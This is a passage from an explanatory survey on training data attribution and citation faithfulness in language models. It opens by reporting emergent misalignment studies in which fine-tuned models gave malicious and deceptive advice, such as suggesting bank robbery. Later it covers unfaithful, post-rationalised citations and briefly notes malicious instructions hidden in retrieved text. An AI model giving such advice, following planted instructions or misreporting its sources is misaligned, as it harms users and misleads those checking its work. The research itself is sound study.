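In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a related surprise, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the models began to give malicious advice and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient* that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. An inventory that listed only the faults in the code would have missed the difference between the two insecure datasets.

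In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers did not cause this. The researchers had generated every fine-tuning example and knew which answers were wrong, but none of the examples mentioned robbing banks.

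A defender of data records could object that the fine-tuning examples were only a small part of what the model had learned from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this objection in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents of the kind used to train models before fine-tuning, and linked the harmful behaviour to stories about villains and domination. A complete record would include those stories, but also everything else in the collection. Vetter and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had first identified internal features of the models that controlled the behaviour.

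Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is less mysterious than it looks. They found that test questions closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. The data therefore allow a fairly good forecast. But closeness was measured in the original model's internal activity as it processed the text, so the same text could be close in one model and distant in another. The researchers also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, which cut the effect by 52.5 per cent on average.

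Other superficial properties of the data matter too. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but attributes most of it to the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A dataset's documentation could easily include the average response length, but few people would have thought to check it when looking for the cause of harmful advice.

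Why narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). Reddy and colleagues found part of the connection by calculating how each training example would change a model's weights. They compared the changes from 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code with those from harmful answers that the fine-tuned models had given on other subjects. In one model, a randomly chosen insecure example resembled the harmful answers more than a secure one did 86.5 per cent of the time. In another model the figure was 60.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

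## Can an output be traced to the training examples behind it?

A trained model's parameters contain no links to the training data, but researchers can start from an output and look for training examples that contributed to it. Some methods search the training data for text that matches the output. Others estimate how the output would differ if the model had never seen a given example. That estimate is closer to what an applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's past loans. Scoring training examples by their contribution to an output is called training data attribution.

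### Searching for the same words

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo language models together with the text it trained them on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in this text, and shows the documents that contain them. For one OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

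Reading all of this for every answer would take too long, so Liu and colleagues sort it in advance. They treat the text from each token onwards as a separate entry and put the entries in dictionary order. Entries that begin with the same phrase are then next to each other, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If a phrase isn't in the list, its longest partial match must be at the start of one of the two entries next to where the phrase would have been. One search from each position in the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts there.

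The tool then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive, at most about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a match and ranks the lowest products first, which favors long phrases with rare words. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

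The search happens after the model has answered, so these documents were not part of its input. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat them as causes of the answer or as citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire at the launch, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

The same article shows how easily people can read too much into a match. The AI company Anthropic had studied the internal steps its Claude model uses to add 36 and 59. Ai2 found the same sum, with its answer, several times in its own training data, and GeekWire concluded that Claude may have simply repeated an answer it had seen. That is possible, but Ai2 had searched a different model's training data, and a model that has seen the answer to one sum may also have learned to add. Testing Claude on sums absent from its training data would be more informative.

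Text matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

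This approach works particularly poorly for decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's written reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation, and about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision may be only a word or two long, and finding the word "refuse" in a million documents would not help an applicant.

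### Estimating the effect of removing an example

In a leave-one-out test, the bank would retrain its model without one past loan and compare the outputs. A bank with 100,000 past loans would have to train 100,000 models to test them all, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. Koh and Liang adapted this tool from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it in this form, slightly simplified here:

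I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example, *z′* is the output to explain, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts something. Reading from right to left:

- ∇L(*z*), the training gradient, lists how the loss on the training example would change if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so this term shows which way the example pushed them.
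- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place, and removing one example moves them very little. Where it is nearly flat, they move further.
- ∇L(*z′*), the query gradient, converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the output.

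A positive score means the output would be less likely without the example. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in loss.

A simple example is a model that gives every applicant the same probability of default, equal to the share of past borrowers who defaulted. If 60 of 100 did, the output is 0.6. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the output minus the true value, and the Hessian is 1. To explain a prediction of default, which has a true value of 1, the query gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A past borrower who defaulted has the same gradient, so the score is −0.4 × 1 × −0.4 = 0.16. Dividing by the 100 borrowers, removing that one should raise the loss by 0.0016. A borrower who repaid has a gradient of 0.6 and a score of −0.24, so removing that borrower should lower the loss by 0.0024. Retraining on the remaining 99 borrowers gives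 the predicted change in both cases.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually break these assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. The formula can be repaired mathematically, but it then no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

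Even the bank's two-weight model from the previous section violates the second assumption. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit its training table equally well, so the loss is flat in one direction and the Hessian has no inverse.

The Hessian is also very large. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Whether high scores find the right examples

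Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples with the highest influence scores are relevant to the output. They chose grammatical patterns and facts that a model would plausibly learn from particular sentences. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences, and kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Then they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

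They compared three approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the Hessian from how gradients vary together, and K-FAC builds it layer by layer from smaller pieces. The baseline was a BM25 keyword search. The table shows the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the target pattern or fact, for the largest grammar model and the two models tested on facts.

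| What the model had learned | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Lower |
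| Facts, from Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest overall. These results use the difference between the scores for a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and someone investigating a real output may not have such a pair. For the patterns with "himself" and "anymore", the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough.

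Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The lists for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Twenty-two per cent, including some already counted, had no verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these verbless sentences to a scaling step that favours very short sentences.

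Some facts may have no identifiable source. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported right. The model trained without the supporting sentences still got roughly 400 of these right, either because the filter had missed some mentions or because related text was enough. The study trained each of its small models only once, and larger models may give different results. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair payments to data owners or to unwarranted blame.

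In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts so that each had a known source. For example, they taught a language model with four billion parameters about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of a more elaborate relative of K-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

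Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two fixable choices. The first is the usual loss, whose gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident about that token. A token predicted with 99 per cent probability counts for a hundredth of what it would under an alternative loss. Such tokens are often the ones that state the fact. The second is averaging the scores over the whole document, which obscures the few that matter. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Influence methods may therefore be capable of much better results than they had been giving, at least for facts that a model learns in fine-tuning.

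### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families. The families score examples by their gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent a text's meaning), or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks. Every method scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

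Rankings from gradients and rankings from embeddings were almost unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test of whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. The pattern was much the same for all seven models, so it doesn't appear to be specific to one of them.

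The methods disagree partly because they differ in what they treat as similar. Schoenegger and Roth found that keyword methods often matched documents on stock phrases in the instructions. Methods using gradients, internal states or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two share no topic. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) found that the training examples with the most helpful influence scores were not necessarily the most similar in wording.

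Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods were correct, and methods that measure different things can disagree without any of them being wrong. Still, a list of "the training examples behind this output" means little without the name of the method that produced it. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A bank accused of training its model on discriminatory past decisions could run several methods and publish the list that looks least incriminating.

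### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If influence scores are right, deleting high-scoring examples and retraining should change the model's behaviour as predicted. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on abstention, where a model declines to answer a question with no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples for four language models by their influence on abstention, then selected the 2.5 per cent that supposedly encouraged it most and the 2.5 per cent that supposedly discouraged it most. They deleted these examples or doubled their weight, retrained the models, and compared the results with those of doing the same to randomly chosen examples.

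The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions but rewrote the answers, either as abstentions or as attempts to answer. This changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did.

The scores therefore identified useful examples to rewrite, but the formula's predictions about giving examples more or less weight mostly failed. Rewriting the answers worked, but this does not show that the original answers had caused the behaviour, because the models learned something new from the rewritten ones.

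Deleting training examples can have little effect on a model, partly because other examples contain the same information. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) proves that a model retrained without randomly chosen examples should, on average, do as well on them as on new examples from the same source. If the bank deletes one borrower who defaulted on a low income, the model still learns the same pattern from the others in the table.

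Deleting whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the sources of a small model's toxic language. Removing the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model worse at ordinary language. When Coalson and colleagues penalised specific toxic passages, which made up about 2 per cent of the tokens, during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

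Deletion sometimes works as expected. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, who removed the sentences that most influenced 15 grammatical patterns, except those that contained the patterns directly. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

### Following the whole training run

Some of these failures may come from poor approximations, and newer methods reduce the error by following the training run. Retraining on the same data can produce a different model, so most methods can at best predict the average effect of removing an example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can predict the effect on one particular model. It works backwards from the last training step to the first, calculating how the weight given to each example affected the final output. This gives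 the influence function exactly, without approximating the Hessian.

To test MAGIC, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this with different selections. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a Google language model, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from very small changes. They removed examples at random, so the results do not show that MAGIC would have succeeded where Luo and colleagues' deletions failed.

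Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A bank could do this for a disputed refusal by a small model, but the developer of a large language model could not do it for every complaint. The method also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on training. Ilyas and Engstrom can often meet this condition by starting the calculation from the model after its first few hundred training steps, but the calculation then leaves out any data from those steps.

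In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved a way of following the training run that takes less computation. Earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with true leave-one-out effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test on GPT-2. For Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 with the smallest training steps, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 with the largest. Errors also build up over the steps that follow an example, so the effects of early examples are the hardest to estimate.

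### From an influential row to the step that changed it

Attribution identifies training rows as the model received them, so it doesn't show whether a value was original or came from a faulty transformation. Data lineage records that history. With both, an investigator can trace an output to a training row, and then to the step that altered that row.

Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, demonstrated this with Titanic passenger records. They trained a small neural network to predict who survived, then used an influence method to rank the training rows behind its prediction for passenger 436, a 14-year-old girl. One of the top three rows was for passenger 234, another girl, whose age was missing from the original data. The provenance graph showed that a preparation step had filled in the median age, so an analyst could see that the prediction might depend partly on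 an invented value. They did not investigate why this row ranked so highly, and suggested only that the passengers might be similar in age or sex.

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into an interactive debugging system. A user can find the training rows that most influenced a bad prediction and follow them through a PROV graph to the code that produced them. If the bank's model wrongly refused someone, the user might trace the refusal to a group of past loans for which a script had converted applicants' incomes from the wrong currency.

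Lazzaro and colleagues' worked example starts from a suspicious column instead of individual rows. They trained a neural network on census data to predict people's income bracket. It was 99.8 per cent accurate on the training data but only 30.75 per cent on test data. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, showed that the model relied heavily on the column for family relationship. The provenance graph led from this column to a line of code that had filled it from the column of correct answers. After they fixed that line, test accuracy rose to 82.54 per cent.

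The two methods were more useful together than either would have been alone. SHAP showed which of the pipeline's 14 feature transformations to inspect, and the lineage contained the faulty code. Correcting that code and retraining the model confirmed the diagnosis, which a ranking of features or rows could not have done.

The polynomials that database researchers use for query results can also help connect training rows with their source rows. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) attaches a polynomial to every prepared training row, with variables that represent source rows. Setting a source row's variable to 0 shows which training rows would disappear if that source row were removed. The method can therefore score the original records, even if a join has spread one of them over many training rows.

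### Who has access to the training data

All of these methods need the training data, and the developers of most large language models do not publish theirs. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work with any model whose provider has the full training data. Influence methods also need the model's weights, and MAGIC needs the model's states during training or a way to recreate them.

A bank that trained its own loan model could have all of this. A bank that sends applications to another company's language model has none of it and must rely on that company to do the tracing. A bank that fine-tunes a model with public weights can trace outputs to its own fine-tuning examples, as Ilyas and Engstrom did with Gemma-2B, but not to the data the model was trained on before that.

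An organization that has the training data may not be free to show it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could expose personal information and copyrighted text. The past loans that most influenced a refusal are other people's financial records, so the bank might be able to show them to an auditor but not to the applicant.

### What exact attribution would leave out

Matlin and colleagues distinguish between which data contributed to a behaviour and how the data shaped the model's computation. They argue that explaining how requires separate evidence linking the data to the model's internal representations and its behaviour. They also warn that the model may not depend on a pattern in the influential examples, even if people can understand that pattern.

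The bank's two possible models from the previous section show why this would be true even if attribution were perfect. One relied mostly on low income and the other mostly on district X, but both gave the same applicant a score of 1. Whichever past loans are deleted before each model is retrained from its original starting weights, both models score the applicant 1 again as long as at least one low-income borrower from district X remains in the table. If none remains, both score the applicant 0 and approve the loan.

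A perfect attribution method would therefore give the same results for both refusals, whichever loans the bank deleted. The influential loans would all have gone to people with low incomes who lived in district X and defaulted. An analyst who concluded from these loans that the model had refused the applicant because of low income would be mostly right about one model and mostly wrong about the other.

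## Does a cited source show what the model relied on?

A cited source lets the reader check a statement, but the model may have got the statement from somewhere else. Citations are common in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Suppose the bank uses such a system to draft its refusal letters. A search program finds the five most relevant passages in the bank's policy manuals and numbers them, and the model has instructions to cite a passage after each statement. In one letter, the model writes that the bank does not lend to people whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income, and cites passage 2.

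These passages are much easier to test than training examples. The bank has all five, and it can remove one and run the model again without retraining it. But the model also retains information from its training, and it may have associated a 40 per cent limit with lending before it received passage 2. Even a full account of how the model wrote the letter would not explain the refusal, which came from the bank's separate credit model.

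### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used that source to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

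Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking a model for the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the nightlife document, the citation is incorrect. Citing the first document is correct but may not be faithful, because the model may have generated the answer from its training and then selected a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text whether or not the model relied on the document.

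A source can also cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose passage 4 sets a 40 per cent limit for mortgages and the model wrongly applies that limit to personal loans. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source "contributive" if it led the model to make a statement and "corroborative" if it supports the statement. Passage 4 would be only contributive, and the bank would need to find it to understand the mistake.

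Some systems choose citations in a separate step. In *MegaMem* (2026), a model writes an answer from retrieved text, and a second module picks the documents that support it. Removing this module did not affect answer quality, but it raised the average number of listed documents from 2.31 to 5.00. These citations can be correct, but they show which documents the module judged to support the answer, not what the first model relied on.

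Many cited pages do not support the facts they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked, but the cited pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

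These models are now several releases old, and the results depend heavily on the test. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one benchmark on which systems scored 78 to 94 per cent for citation accuracy, and another on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9 per cent of those that did exist did not support the claim they were cited for.

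A reader who only wants to know whether the bank has a 40 per cent rule can check passage 2. Faithfulness matters when someone treats the citation as an explanation of how the model came to write the sentence.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalisation, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated on a smaller model. One of Khan and Bhuyan's cases shows how it works:

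1. The model receives a question and five passages. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it answers "Heath Ledger" and cites passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite. Here they add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
3. They ask the same question again. The model still answers "Heath Ledger" but now cites passage 4, although passage 1 is still there and unchanged.

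Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else. They did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words.

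Khan and Bhuyan added this comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the comparison rate is zero by design, because deleting the four planted words restores the original input, and with the settings they used, the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If a citation moves, the planted words must therefore have caused it.

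| Question set | Source of the passages | Claims tested | Claims for which the model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan do not know why the rate was so much lower for RAGTruth, which differs in having web text and longer answers.

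In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. This rate does not show post-rationalisation, because the researchers had selected only passages that the model already cited, so the rate without planting was 100 per cent. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, the effect of planting was 11 to 20 percentage points.

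The study also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes it cite more faithfully. It used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None showed a detectable improvement in citation, though the study may have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points. R-Search did slightly worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9 per cent.

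This is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on the citations. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches, as they normally do.

### What a moved citation proves

The planting test shows that citations can depend on wording, but it doesn't directly show that the answer came from somewhere other than the cited passage. The model may have used the mention of Ledger in passage 1 both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. It may also have answered from its training data about the film and used neither passage.

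Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites passage 4, since passage 4 does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the" after the planting. They have not checked by hand how many cases fit this more charitable interpretation. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the added words do not change what the model relies on.

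A citation that stays in place can also be unfaithful. A model that answered from its training could keep citing passage 1 because that passage's wording is still the closest match. The 14 per cent for NQ therefore doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful, and the true share could be higher or lower.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly where the answer came from. They look for a date or number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it gives the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original value.

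When given passages altered to date the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B replied that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when a date for the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and it cited two of the altered passages.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of testable claims came from memory by this measure. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages. No citation for a claim from memory could be correct, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. An earlier version of the test had left that value in the passage titles, where a model could still read it. Fixing this reduced the share of claims from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to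 8.2 per cent.

The rate also depends on how far the new value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues concede that the test partly measures resistance to contradiction. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully and used good judgment. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but warned that the source might be wrong.

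Strict instructions may stop a model from using its memory when the passages clearly lack the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it was given. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly. This result is less informative about cases like the bank's, where a passage does contain the answer.

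Checking whether a cited source supports a statement would not show whether the model relied on that source. Abbas and colleagues tried this check using a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. It did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. This was partly a limitation of the checker, because the passages had been altered and a careful reader would have noticed that they contradicted the answers from memory. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the model's memory often agree, so even a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

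When the model's memory and the cited source agree, it may be impossible to say that the model relied on one and not the other. The same problem arises when an applicant is refused after missing two payments, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model may also know an answer without relying on its memory of it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when it was given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of these cases.

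### Removing passages to see what changes

Another approach is to remove parts of the input and see whether the model would still give the same answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, does this for many random combinations of sentences:

1. Split the retrieved text into sentences, and remove each one with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate how likely the model would be to write its original statement from the sentences that remain.
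3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with different random selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the likelihood from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log-odds of the statement = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight *w*₁ is that sentence's score. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of the statement divided by the probability of its absence. Unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a formula that adds up effects. If removing a sentence lowers the probability from 90 to 50 per cent, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0, and the sentence gets a score of 2.2.

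The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs can be enough even for a long text. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences, and ContextCite identified two of them as mainly responsible. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

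Adding up effects can mislead when several passages contain the same information. Suppose passages 2 and 5 both state the bank's 40 per cent limit, and either one is enough for the model to include it in the letter. The best-fitting formula gives each passage a weight of 2:

| Passages present | Actual log-odds | Log-odds from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 4 |
| Only one | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 |

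The formula predicts that removing one passage would lower the probability from 98 to 88 per cent, but the actual probability would stay at 95 per cent. Removing passages one at a time would be no better, because each would appear to have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such repetition to cause problems for ContextCite, and they suggest checking the formula's predictions against extra removals.

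ContextCite can also miss indirect effects. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for the birth year may appear to have no effect on the stated age. A passage that fully supports an answer may also get a low score because the model had already learned the answer in training.

Despite these problems, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing sentences better than methods based on similar wording or on the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it links parts of a text. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Laws of Context Allocation* that a removal test could distinguish documents containing an answer from documents on the same topic without one, while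 keyword and similarity scores did no better than chance.

When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to identify which answers a model had given from memory, it did no better than chance. They argue that removing a passage measures how much it adds to the likelihood of a statement, not whether the statement came from it. If several passages contain the same fact, or the model also remembers it, removing one passage has little effect even if the statement came from that passage.

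### Influential passages without citations

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compare the documents that a model cites with those that affect its answer. Their system retrieves ten documents for each question, and the model can cite at most two. It then removes one document at a time and has the model write a new answer. Each document gets an influence score:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

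Both changes range from 0, for no difference, to 1, for nothing in common.

In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so a check of its citations would have found nothing wrong. But only one of those documents counted as influential, and so did seven that the model had not cited. The researchers suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer.

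This example is weaker evidence than it looks. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so about half of the documents tend to count as influential regardless of the size of their effects. The mean score here was 0.97 out of 1. If that is the average for all ten documents, even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document seems to have changed most of the wording, but not necessarily the meaning. For example, changing "yes" to "both were American" would get the maximum score for a difference in wording.

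The model also had only 3 billion parameters and may have been unusually sensitive to changes in its input. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated the system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run because it would have taken about ten times as much computation. Their study therefore does not show how common this gap between citation and influence is. A low score on the removal test would not prove that a document had no effect, since removing it could change the model's internal probabilities without changing the words of its answer.

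### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to find out what determines whether it adds a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with a document that was either relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to cite.

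Many components contributed to the decision. An important early step matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Replacing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question with those from the other run was enough to restore or remove the citation behaviour, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

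Changing the output of these components changed the citations but had little effect on the answers. Increasing their output by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and barely changed how often the answers were correct. Reducing the output of a different selection of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

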